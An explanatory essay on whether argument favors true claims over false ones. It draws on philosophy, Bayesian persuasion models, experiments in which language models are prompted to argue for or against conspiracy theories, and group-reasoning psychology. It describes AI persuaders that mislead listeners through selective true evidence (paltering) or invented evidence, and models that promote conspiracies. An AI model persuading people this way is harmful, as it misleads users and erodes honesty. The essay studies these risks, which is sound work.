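# Whether argument favors truth when AI persuaders argue for false claims

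## What would it mean for argument to favor truth?

The idea that argument favors truth is old in philosophy and politics. It holds that the reasons for a true claim tend to be better than the reasons for a false one, that listeners tend to notice, and that more arguing therefore leaves people with more accurate beliefs. Many defenses of free speech rely on this idea. For a long time it was hard to test, because the same person rarely argues both sides of a question with equal skill and effort. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do that. A researcher can have a model argue to one person that a claim is true and to another that it is false, then compare how far each person's beliefs moved.

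### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Much of the recent discussion borrows its terms from Scott Alexander's (2017) blog essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. The essay responds to Tim Harford and Nathan Robinson, who had both found that facts and logic do little to change minds and recommended adding stories and emotional appeals. Alexander objected that those tools work for anyone who uses them. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company paid for. If both sides have good film-makers, Alexander expects the two films to be equally convincing, whatever the facts about smoking.

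Alexander calls tools that work equally well for either side symmetric weapons. Violence is his plainest case, since a punch lands as hard for one side as for the other. Rhetoric is another, since it worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. A side that relies on symmetric weapons should win about half the time, through luck or better film-makers, which he calls winning "by coincidence". An asymmetric weapon is stronger in the hands of those who are right. He counts logical debate as one because the side that is right can bring stronger evidence and cite more experts, and because logic, done properly, "can only prove things that are true".

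Alexander writes of "good guys" and "bad guys", which mixes being right with being good; only being right matters here. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, a short reference entry on the term, cites a warning by the blogger Davis Kingsley that some asymmetric methods favor the wrong side. Argument might be one of them if a liar can invent evidence that is more convincing than the real evidence.

Alexander attaches demanding conditions to his claim for debate. In the ideal case everyone is "charitable and intelligent and wise", which he grants may never happen. For a debate to be productive at all, he requires at least that two people with opposing views choose to talk to each other, respect each other, and each accept that they may be the one who is wrong. They must also agree on the question and stay on it, with time to look up simple facts and nobody keeping score in front of an audience.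 Even then, he expects victories to be slow and partial. He describes truth as a "weak signal" that each mind picks up slightly better than chance, so its advantage in any single conversation ought to be small. A small advantage can still matter, since by his reckoning convincing 2% of people would have flipped three of the four US presidential elections before he wrote.

A chat with an AI persuader, a language model instructed to change someone's belief in a given direction, meets some of these standards. The exchange goes both ways, has no audience, and stays on one topic. But the model is assigned its side before the first message and is told to persuade. If truth did badly in such chats, Alexander's claim about good-faith debate could still be right. But truth's advantage would not hold up when one party lacks good faith, which is the case to worry about if people use these systems to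 mislead.

### Aristotle, Milton and Mill

Aristotle's first reason for studying persuasion, in *Rhetoric*, is that true and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites", so when judges decide wrongly, he blames the speakers on the right side. He accepts that a trained speaker can argue either side, but thinks the facts do not support both equally well, and that what is true is practically always easier to prove and to believe. But he also writes that some audiences will not learn even from a speaker with exact knowledge, and that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. Truth's advantage therefore depends on a competent speaker and a judge whose emotions have not been manipulated.

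In 1644, John Milton used the claim to argue against a law for licensing the press, which Parliament had passed the year before, as Solomon recounts in *History Speaks*. He asks in *The Areopagitica* who ever knew truth to lose to falsehood "in a free and open encounter", and answers that truth can win without licensing if it is given room. (The freedoms he asked for were "partial and restricted", according to Cambridge University Library.) Milton's encounter includes both sides, but someone who talks with an AI persuader usually hears only one, plus whatever objections they can raise themselves. If truth wins mainly because listeners can compare the two sides, it is less likely to win in a one-sided conversation.

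John Stuart Mill was less sure of the outcome. In *On Liberty* (1859), he reckons that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident. In his view, people's ability to correct their errors rescues human opinion. Wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument", provided somebody brings the facts and arguments before people's minds. He also says that people suppress facts and misstate the case all the time, often in perfect good faith.

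In *On Liberty*, Mill calls the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces, and he lists religious movements that rulers put down. This best-known doubt of his is about persecution and doesn't cover open debate. He thinks truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it, until one of its reappearances falls at a favorable time and it gathers enough strength to last. That advantage works over centuries, so we can't use it to predict the outcome of a ten-minute conversation.

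### How a persuasion experiment works

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions, which are called the prompt. Whoever runs the system can write part of the prompt that the user never sees. In a persuasion experiment, this hidden part names the claim and the side to take. Guardrails are the training and rules that developers use to make a model refuse harmful requests or limit its response to them. A model with strong guardrails may refuse to argue for a false claim, so researchers also report compliance, the share of conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side.

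Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used what has become the usual design. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and to say why. A language model summarized each answer in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). After a conversation, the participant rated the same statement again. Belief change is the difference between the two ratings.

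Participants were randomly assigned to conversations to make the groups alike in politics, stubbornness and everything else that might matter, so that a difference between them at the end must come from the conversation or from luck. In the second study, some participants talked with a model that argued against their theory. The control group talked with a model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group and by 1.4 points in the control group.

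That 1.4 is why a control group is worth having. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. Some of them will have given their first rating when they were unusually convinced, and would have rated the theory slightly lower the second time whatever happened in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed this drop to the conversation.

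Chance in who signs up and who is assigned to each group also makes every result uncertain, and a confidence interval shows the size of that uncertainty. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that arguing with the model lowered belief by 16.8 points more than a control conversation did, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.8 to 19.7. If researchers ran the same experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true average effect. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a modest one.

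### Why an argument for any side is now cheap

Arguing well used to take a person's time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers selected the most persuasive members of a pool of ordinary people and paid them bonuses averaging about £8 per conversation, plus a prize pool, to get their best effort. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) puts the computing cost of one AI persuasion conversation at about $0.05. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a performance bonus and the other is a computing cost, but the gap is very wide.

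Reaching a listener is now the expensive part. The same 2025 estimate rises to $3.68 per conversation when it includes the advertising needed to get someone to open the chat. Even that cost disappears when people come with their own questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance.

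AI can produce an argument for five cents, whether the claim it supports is true or false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that once arguments cost almost nothing to produce, their persuasiveness is what matters. Cheap arguments help truth spread if true claims persuade better, but otherwise they help people spreading false claims as much as people spreading true ones.

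### The truth advantage as a number

The truth advantage is how much further a persuader moves people toward its side when that side is true than when it is false:

truth advantage = (average change toward the assigned side when it is true) − (average change toward the assigned side when it is false)

Suppose 200 people are unsure whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon (it is not), and they rate the claim 50 on average. An AI persuader argues against the claim with half of them, and their average falls to 38, which is 12 points toward the true side. It argues for the claim with the other half, and their average rises to 59, which is 9 points toward the false side. The truth advantage is 12 − 9 = 3 points. If the second group's average had risen to 64, the truth advantage would have been 12 − 14 = −2 points, and the persuader would have been more persuasive when arguing for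 the false claim.

Drift distorts this comparison more than it would an ordinary experiment, because the two persuaders push in opposite directions and each point of drift counts twice. Suppose a control group, chatting about cats and dogs, slips from 50 to 49. That one point of drift inflates the measured effect of the persuader pushing ratings down and reduces that of the persuader pushing them up. Correcting for it changes the effects from 12 and 9 to 11 and 10, so the advantage shrinks from 3 points to 1. Costello and colleagues, who tested both directions on conspiracy theories, ran no control group because control participants in earlier work had hardly moved. The choice is defensible, since their participants started near the middle of the scale, where there is less reason to expect drift than among convinced believers. Starting near the middle also leaves equal room to move up and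 down, unlike starting at 90.

Taking the difference between two effects also increases chance error. If each effect in the example, before any correction, is accurate to within 2 points, their difference is accurate only to within about 2.8 (the square root of 2² + 2²). A measured advantage of 3 points would be barely distinguishable from zero. Experiments that find "no truth advantage" can therefore miss a small one, and Alexander's weak signal would lead us to expect a small one.

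A clearly positive truth advantage could have several causes. Listeners may have recognized the flaws in the false case, the false claim may have had less to support it, or the model may have refused to argue for it. One of the models that Costello and colleagues tested mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. When a model refuses, an average over every conversation includes the effect of the developer's safeguards, while an average over only the compliant conversations comes closer to measuring the effect of the arguments. Jones and colleagues, who used reasoning questions with known answers, recorded their prediction of a truth advantage before they collected any data. They measured it both by the shift in a person's confidence and by whether the persuader convinced the person.

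### Five things the phrase can mean

The formula above concerns average change, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Suppose one persuader moves each of 100 people by 10 points toward a false claim. Another moves 20 people out of 100 by 50 points toward a true claim and leaves the other 80 where they were. Both averages are 10, but everyone in the first group is only slightly less sure, whereas 20 people in the second have changed their minds. Truth could therefore have an advantage in large changes even if it has none on average. For this reason, researchers also count large changes, for instance moves of 40 points or more, or the share of people who cross the midpoint of the scale. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the model ended below the midpoint, against 2.4% of the control group.

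Argument could also favor truth over time. The belief a person reports right after a conversation may not last a week, so the same researchers followed up with their participants after 10 days and again after two months. A true belief might outlast a false one simply because later reading and corrections keep supporting it. This sense of "favoring truth" is the closest to Mill's, and it could hold even if arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive at first.

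Someone can lean toward a claim privately and still not want to share it publicly. Costello and colleagues therefore had participants write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. A difference in what people share might matter more for a whole society's beliefs than a difference of a few points in how they rate a claim privately.

The last meaning concerns the persuader's honesty. A researcher can add a truth constraint to the prompt, an instruction to persuade with accurate statements only, and test whether the model becomes less persuasive for false claims but not for true ones. Of the five meanings, this is the closest to Alexander's point that logic can prove only true things. But accurate statements can still mislead. Alexander himself repeats Harford's account of tobacco companies that paid for sound research into every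 cause of disease except smoking, to draw the public's attention to those other causes. How much a truth constraint weakens the case for false claims depends on how persuasive someone can be just by choosing which true things to mention.

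## Why should truth be easier to argue for, and when does that reasoning fail?

Aristotle and Alexander both rely on the idea that the world contains more evidence for true claims than for false ones. Probability theory has a precise version of this idea. If someone reports evidence honestly and the listener weighs it correctly, the listener's belief in a true claim rises on average. But a persuader doesn't report evidence honestly, and economists have worked out what happens when the person supplying the evidence wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion.

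### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

Suppose a company has run ten small, independent trials of a new drug, and a listener thinks the drug is as likely to work as not. If the drug works, each trial has a 0.7 probability of a favorable result. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.3, because some patients recover anyway.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a favorable trial it is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the listener multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1, a belief of 50%, become 2.33 to 1, a belief of 70%. An unfavorable trial has the inverse ratio, 0.3/0.7, so it lowers a 50% belief to 30% and cancels out one favorable trial.

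A drug that works typically has seven favorable trials and three unfavorable ones. Three of each cancel, leaving four favorable trials. Each of these multiplies the odds that the drug works by 2.33, which brings them to about 29.6 to 1, or a belief of 97%. For a drug that doesn't work, the typical counts are reversed, and belief falls to 3%.

By chance, just under 5% of working drugs would have more unfavorable trials than favorable ones, and even a complete and honest report of those trials would mislead. Across all possible counts of favorable and unfavorable trials, belief that a working drug works averages about 87%.

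### Why honest evidence helps true claims on average

The general result needs only a little algebra. Write p for the prior, the listener's belief in a claim H before any evidence. Write P(e|H) for the probability of evidence e if H is true, and P(e) for its overall probability, given the listener's uncertainty about H. Let r(e) = P(e|H)/P(e). By Bayes' rule, the posterior (the belief after seeing e) is p × r(e). If H is true, evidence e turns up with probability P(e|H), which equals P(e) × r(e), so

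expected posterior given H = Σ P(e|H) × p × r(e) = p × Σ P(e) × r(e)²

The last sum is the average of r² over the evidence the listener might see. The average of r is Σ P(e) × r(e) = Σ P(e|H) = 1. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the sum is at least 1 and the expected posterior is at least p. The expected posterior equals p only if r(e) is 1 for everything the listener might see, meaning the evidence is uninformative. In the drug example, a single trial of a working drug has a 0.7 chance of raising belief from 50% to 70% and a 0.3 chance of lowering it to 30%, so the expected posterior is 58%.

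Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, asked many colleagues in economics and statistics whether they knew this result. None of them did, but it didn't surprise them. The statistician I. J. Good gave a stronger version in a 1965 article and credited Turing.

The words "on average" in their title matter because honest evidence can raise the average belief in a true claim while making most listeners a little less sure of it. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If it is loaded, a single throw has an 80% chance of showing another number, which lowers her belief to 9.6%, and a 20% chance of showing a five, which raises it to 11.8%. Her average belief after the throw is then 10.06%, slightly above where she started.

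However, honest evidence can mislead a listener only to a limited extent. Francetich and Kreps show that a listener who initially gives a true claim a 50% probability has at most a 15% chance of ending up below 1%, no matter when she stops listening.

All this assumes that the listener knows how likely each piece of evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Such a listener's belief can't rise on average in both cases. In the drug example, it averages 87% if the drug works and 13% if it doesn't, which average to the prior of 50%. If a persuader reliably raises belief whether or not the claim is true, the listener must be wrong about how the persuader came to present that evidence. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a formula for the error when a listener gives some weight to a source other than the real one. Average belief can then drift from the prior, and the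 drift disappears if the listener puts full weight on the real source.

The result also helps explain why people on opposite sides can both expect debate to help them. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions on the beliefs and the evidence, each person expects more information to bring the other's belief closer to their own. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug works and then sees one more honest trial. Someone who is 90% sure that the drug works expects the trial to move the listener to about 56% on average, while someone who is 90% sure that it doesn't work expects about 44%. Both are reasoning correctly from their own beliefs, so a person's confidence that open debate will vindicate their side isn't evidence that the side is right.

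### What an advocate can do with the same trials

Now suppose the listener hears about the trials only from the company's sales representative, who wants people to believe that the drug works. The representative mentions every favorable trial and leaves out the rest, and the listener assumes she has heard the whole record. If the drug works, she hears of seven favorable trials and ends up 99.7% confident that it does. If it doesn't work, she hears of three and still ends up 93% confident that it does. Misleading someone with individually true statements in this way is called paltering. The true claim still has a 7-point advantage. In odds, the case for the working drug is about 30 times as strong (377 to 1 against 13 to 1), but most of that difference is lost in percentages because they can't go above 100.

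A short conversation removes most of the benefit of having more evidence. A drug that works typically has seven favorable trials to choose from, and a drug that doesn't has three. If the representative has time for only three trials, the listener ends at 93% in both cases, and even the 7 points disappear. Across all possible counts, truth keeps a small advantage because 38% of drugs that don't work have fewer than three favorable trials.

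Fabrication removes truth's advantage. A representative who invents four more favorable trials for a useless drug can make the listener 99.7% confident that it works, the same as if the representative had reported only the favorable trials of a working drug. That is higher than the 97% reached by someone who reports all ten trials of a working drug, including the three failures.

Lying is less attractive if the listener sometimes catches it. Suppose she has a 20% chance of spotting each invented trial, and returns to 50% confidence if she spots even one. She will miss all four only 41% of the time, so lying leaves her confidence at about 70% on average. The representative would do better to cite only the three real trials, which would bring her to 93%. A modest risk of exposure can therefore deter an advocate from lying, but it doesn't deter paltering.

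A listener who knows more about the record is much harder to mislead. Suppose a public registry lists ten trials, and she knows that the representative has shown her every favorable one. When she hears the same report of three favorable trials that left the earlier listener at 93%, she concludes that the other seven were unfavorable, and her belief falls to 3%.

| What the listener hears | What she takes it to be | Belief if the drug works | Belief if it doesn't |
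|---|---|---|---|
| All ten trials | The whole record | 97% | 3% |
| Every favorable trial | The whole record | 99.7% | 93% |
| Three favorable trials | The whole record | 93% | 93% |
| Seven favorable trials, real or invented | The whole record | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Every favorable trial | The favorable part of ten trials | 97% | 3% |

The figures are for the typical counts of seven and three. Belief starts at 50% in every row, so the truth advantage of an advocate for the drug is the difference between the last two columns.

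### When the listener can tell that something is missing

The listener with the registry behaves like the buyer in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), which describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more he sells. He can conceal any of the data or be vague about them, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Nobody argues against the salesman, but the buyer can tell when he is holding something back.

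Under these assumptions the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. Suppose buyers at first treat a silent salesman's product as average. Any salesman with a better product gains by showing his data, so only those in the worse half stay silent, and buyers lower their estimate of silent salesmen's products. Salesmen with the better products in that half then gain by disclosing, and so on, until only the one with the worst product has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom's shorter proof starts from the fact that the salesman can always disclose everything, so any other strategy he chooses must serve him at least as well. But a buyer who understands that strategy can't overestimate quality on average, so it can't serve the salesman better either.

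Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the most favorable ones, like the representative with time for three trials. But Milgrom's buyer knows that the salesman picked them. If she knows that there are ten trials, learning that at least three were favorable should raise her belief that the drug works only from 50% to 62%, since most useless drugs would also have three favorable trials. If the representative has fewer than three to show, her belief falls to almost zero. Averaged over all possible counts, her belief is 62% if the drug works and 38% if it doesn't. Truth therefore has an advantage of about 23 points with a skeptical listener, compared with almost none with a trusting listener in the same conversation.

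The hardest condition to meet outside the model is that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom calls this an extreme form of verification. He suggests a version in which the buyer can't check how much data the salesman has, but leaves it for others to work out. If the listener in the drug example instead thinks it equally likely that the company ran three trials or ten, and the representative shows her three favorable ones and says there are no others, she should end at about 55%. She would end at 3% if she knew there were ten trials and 93% if she knew there were three. Most questions people argue about have no registry, and a listener can't know how many good objections a speaker has left out.

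### Choosing which evidence will exist

An advocate who can't lie or conceal anything may still get to choose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge will convict if her estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but he must by law report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

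With no investigation, the judge would always acquit. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she therefore believes the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

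On average, the judge's beliefs still move toward the truth. Her belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50% for guilty defendants and falls to about 21% on average for innocent ones. Yet half of the people she convicts are innocent. Bayes' rule keeps her average belief across all defendants at 30%, but the prosecutor can still arrange for her belief to just reach the threshold for conviction in as many cases as possible. An experimenter who measured average belief would find that argument favored truth here, while one who counted people crossing the midpoint would also find many pushed to the wrong verdict.

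The prosecutor's gain depends on the judge having to make a yes-or-no decision and on the prosecutor having no opponent. A defense lawyer who could order her own tests might expose the weakness of the prosecutor's tests.

### What changes when a rival speaks

Milton trusted competition to bring out the truth. In later work on competing persuaders, Gentzkow and Kamenica say the same belief underlies adversarial courts and rules on media ownership. Competition works very well in the drug example. If a competitor's representative presents every unfavorable trial, the listener hears all ten results and ends at 97% or 3%, even if she never thinks about what the first speaker left out.

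Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this works, again assuming that listeners can verify whatever the parties reveal. If the listener is well informed about the issue and the parties' motives, and draws the right conclusions from silence, competition may be unnecessary. Otherwise, competition is not always enough. Two companies that sell the same drug are rivals, for instance, but neither will bring up the trials in which it failed. Competition can make up for the listener's weaknesses when the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, whatever the truth is, someone taking part must want it known.

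Time limits weaken this protection too. If each representative can present only three trials, the listener typically hears three for the drug and three against it, whether or not it works, and stays at 50%. The rival has kept her from believing a falsehood but hasn't helped her find the truth. He helps more if he can use his time to show that the other side invented a trial or left one out. Proposals for AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, rely on this kind of exposure.

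### Alexander's own doubts

The models above depend on listeners being able to judge the evidence in front of them. Alexander questions this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an older essay that he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. He then felt the same about the rebuttals, the rebuttals to those, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe historians. They were nearly as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so some of the arguments that convinced him had to be wrong. He decided he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and accepted the views of archaeology professors.

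Alexander defends this as good Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his belief. That is also the right response to a sales representative who can invent trials without risk. But it is strictly correct only if true and false arguments are equally convincing. If true arguments convinced Alexander 90% of the time and false ones 80%, being convinced should raise his belief from 50% to 53%. Refusing to update at all loses a little information, but that may be reasonable for someone who would otherwise update much too far.

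Alexander limits this distrust to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people are right to go further and refuse any conclusion that sounds weird, since a more skilled arguer could otherwise talk them into anything. He acknowledges that this leads people to reject some true claims, because in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He writes that people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. A law student replied in the comments with the history of eugenics, in which, the student wrote, nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student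 considers wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, and the student concedes that he may just have been lucky.

A listener who ignores arguments gives truth no advantage, since arguments for true and false claims alike leave her mind unchanged. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), also on Slate Star Codex, Alexander considers a worse possibility, that argument favors the wrong side on some questions. People with unlimited intelligence, evidence and time might all reach the truth, but each extra bit of effort won't necessarily bring them closer. At fifteen, Alexander thought minimum wages obviously helped the poor. At twenty he thought basic economics showed they did harm, and at twenty-five that newer studies made them look good again. By thirty he was "hopelessly confused". He calls a question an epistemic trap if the easy arguments mostly favor the wrong side and the hard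 ones the right side, so that people who study it get more wrong before they get less wrong.

The drug example can produce one. Suppose the drug doesn't work, and the three favorable trials are easy to understand while the seven unfavorable ones take statistical training. A listener who learns the easy results first goes from 50% to 93% confidence that it works, even though nobody has lied to her or hidden anything. She needs to understand three of the unfavorable trials to get back to 50%, and all seven to reach 3%.

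*Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* describes two other ways for the right side to lose. First, some people have good reasons that they can't put into words. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds it easy to argue autistic patients into admitting that their repetitive movements do them no good. But the patients end up hating psychiatrists who win that argument, and he thinks the movements do help them in ways they can't explain. Similarly, if the defender of a working drug could describe only one of its seven successful trials while the critic described all three failures, a listener would be only 16% confident that the drug works. Second, the format can be too short for the better argument. Alexander thinks members of Congress should be paid far more, because raising their salaries to $1 million would cost each person about $2, and even slightly better decisions would repay that hundreds of times over.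 He expects he would lose that argument on Twitter to anyone who asked why he wanted to give money to millionaires while single mothers go hungry.

These cases illustrate the idea better than they support it, because Alexander himself decides who is right. His largest example is British intellectuals' support for socialism around 1900, a quarter of a century before the best arguments against it appeared, and he tells communist readers to think of a different example. It is also unclear how common such traps are. The result about honest evidence applies at every stage of an inquiry, including the early stage when people know only the easy arguments. Traps can therefore be typical only where easy arguments systematically favor the wrong side and listeners don't realize it, since listeners who did would discount those arguments.

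Alexander accepts a reader's reply to an earlier post in the series, which said that questioning traditions and demanding reasons is itself a tradition some five hundred years old, and that the civilization that practiced it has landed on the moon. He also denies that he is giving up on rationality. He argues that if people are bad at telling what is true, it is more urgent to improve. One of his practical suggestions is to put less competitive pressure on unpopular ideas, because a good idea may need time before anyone can defend it well. For a while, the theory that the Earth goes around the Sun explained less than its rival, and it survived because people tolerated it.

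His earlier essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, contains another possible answer, which is that a thousand trustworthy people can pool their weakly reliable judgments so that their errors cancel, if those errors are independent. In an epistemic trap, the same easy arguments push everyone in the same direction, so pooling would only make the group more confident in its mistake.

### When theory predicts a truth advantage

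Truth has an advantage only if the evidence favors it and listeners can recognize that. If each trial were favorable with probability 0.6 for a working drug and 0.4 for a useless one, a full and honest report would typically leave the listener 69% sure the drug works if it does and 31% sure if it doesn't, instead of 97% and 3%. Even an honest conversation should give truth only a small advantage when people know little about the question or the good arguments are hard to follow.

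When a persuader supplies the evidence, truth's advantage also depends on some protection against invented evidence. The listener can check claims, a rival can expose lies, or the persuader can be unwilling to lie. Fact-checking may not catch selective evidence, because every statement in it may be true. To guard against it, either the listener must know roughly what a complete case would include and count omissions against the speaker, or someone who wants the opposite conclusion must supply what was left out. More time also helps, because an advocate for a false claim runs out of real evidence sooner than an advocate for a true one.

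A chat with a single AI persuader meets few of these conditions. No rival argues the other side, the conversation lasts minutes, and the reader usually can't tell what the model has left out. If she trusts what she reads, theory predicts that truth will have an advantage of a few points when the model uses only real evidence and none when it invents evidence freely. The advantage should be larger for people who already know the subject, because they can think of the missing objections themselves.

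## Do people arguing with each other settle on true answers?

Truth should do well when listeners can judge the evidence and someone else can point out what a speaker left out. A few people working on a problem together come close to meeting these conditions. Over decades of studying such groups, psychologists have found that on some problems, one person with the right answer convinces nearly everyone else. On others, the group adopts the majority's answer, or discussion makes the group's error worse.

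### Biased speakers and stricter listeners

People who reason alone mostly look for reasons to keep believing what they already believe, a habit called confirmation bias, and they settle for weak ones. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber think this makes sense if reasoning evolved for arguing with others. Their argumentative theory of reasoning starts from the fact that communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers, so listeners need ways to avoid being misled. They judge how competent and well-meaning the speaker is, and they check new claims against what they already believe. But a listener who relied only on these checks would reject a surprising true claim from anyone she had no special reason to trust. The speaker can get around this by arguing from things the listener already accepts and showing her that they commit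 her to the conclusion.

The theory predicts one-sided arguments, because a speaker who wants to convince someone gains little by giving reasons against her own view. A listener who disagrees has to be more demanding. In a discussion, each person argues for one answer while the others look for flaws in the argument, so the group can reason well even though none of its members is impartial.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge their own arguments without knowing it. They asked 237 Americans to solve five short logic problems online and explain each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, along with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else. On one problem, the researchers told each participant that she had given an answer she hadn't given, and presented her real answer and explanation as another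 person's. Just over half said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written themselves.

They were also better than chance at telling which of their arguments were sound, accepting 59% of those for valid answers and 34% of those for invalid ones. At these rates, finding an argument convincing should raise a listener's belief in its conclusion from 50% to about 63%, so it is weak evidence of truth. Some of the gap may come from differences between the people rather than the arguments, since those who wrote a valid argument were probably better at logic and so better judges too.

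### The selection task

The best-known problem in this research is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The proposed rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

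Most people choose the E, often together with the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number can break the rule, so you need to check whether the E has an odd number on its back and whether the 7 has a vowel. The K can't break the rule because it isn't a vowel, and the 4 can't because it is even.

Someone who has seen this can explain it in one sentence, by asking what would follow if there were a vowel behind the 7. The others can check her point using only what is in front of them, without having to trust her or look anything up. Once they see it, they find it hard to go back to choosing the 4.

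David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to college students in 1998. Of the students working alone, 10% to 20% solved it, compared with 70% to 80% of those who discussed it in small groups. If each member of a group of five has a 10% to 20% chance of solving the task alone, the group has a 41% to 67% chance of including at least one solver. The groups did slightly better than that, which suggests that some worked out the answer together. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people, including specialists, underestimate how much discussion helps.

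Mercier and Sperber argue that the groups did not simply follow their cleverest member, because transcripts of the discussions show that most participants changed their answer only after they were thoroughly convinced that it was wrong. Cleverness would also be a poor guide to the right answer, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the task.

### Arguments or confidence

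A more serious rival explanation is that groups follow their most confident member. If people who have the right answer are also surer of it, such groups will usually be right, whatever the arguments. To separate the effect of arguments from that of confidence, Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), collected written arguments from earlier participants, with no signs of how sure the writers were. They then gave each new participant an argument against her own answer.

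One experiment used short arithmetic puzzles. In one, people had to work out the price of a ball that is $1.00 cheaper than a bat, when the pair costs $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10. The other experiments used a logic problem. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know, because the problem doesn't say whether Linda is married.

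| Problem | Wrong at first, changed to the right answer | Right at first, changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
| Paul and Linda, one argument for each answer | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Paul and Linda, five randomly chosen arguments for each answer | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |

The two columns describe different people, so the enormous difference between them is weaker evidence of a truth advantage than it looks. Those in the last column had already understood the problem, which made them unusually hard to mislead.

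In a smaller but more telling control experiment, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer. They showed people the same arguments as before. Among those who started with "cannot be determined", the argument for "yes" had persuaded 42% when it was valid, but it persuaded 1 of 26 when it was invalid. Both groups started from the same answer and read the same words, so the difference of 38 percentage points must come mainly from whether the argument was valid.

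Participants who were most confident in their wrong answer to the original problem were as likely to give it up as less confident participants. When 22 groups of Swiss students discussed the problem face to face, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups where at least one member had solved it alone adopted the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. Many students could then solve new versions, including one with a different answer, so they had done more than copy an answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups that could argue, but spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers.

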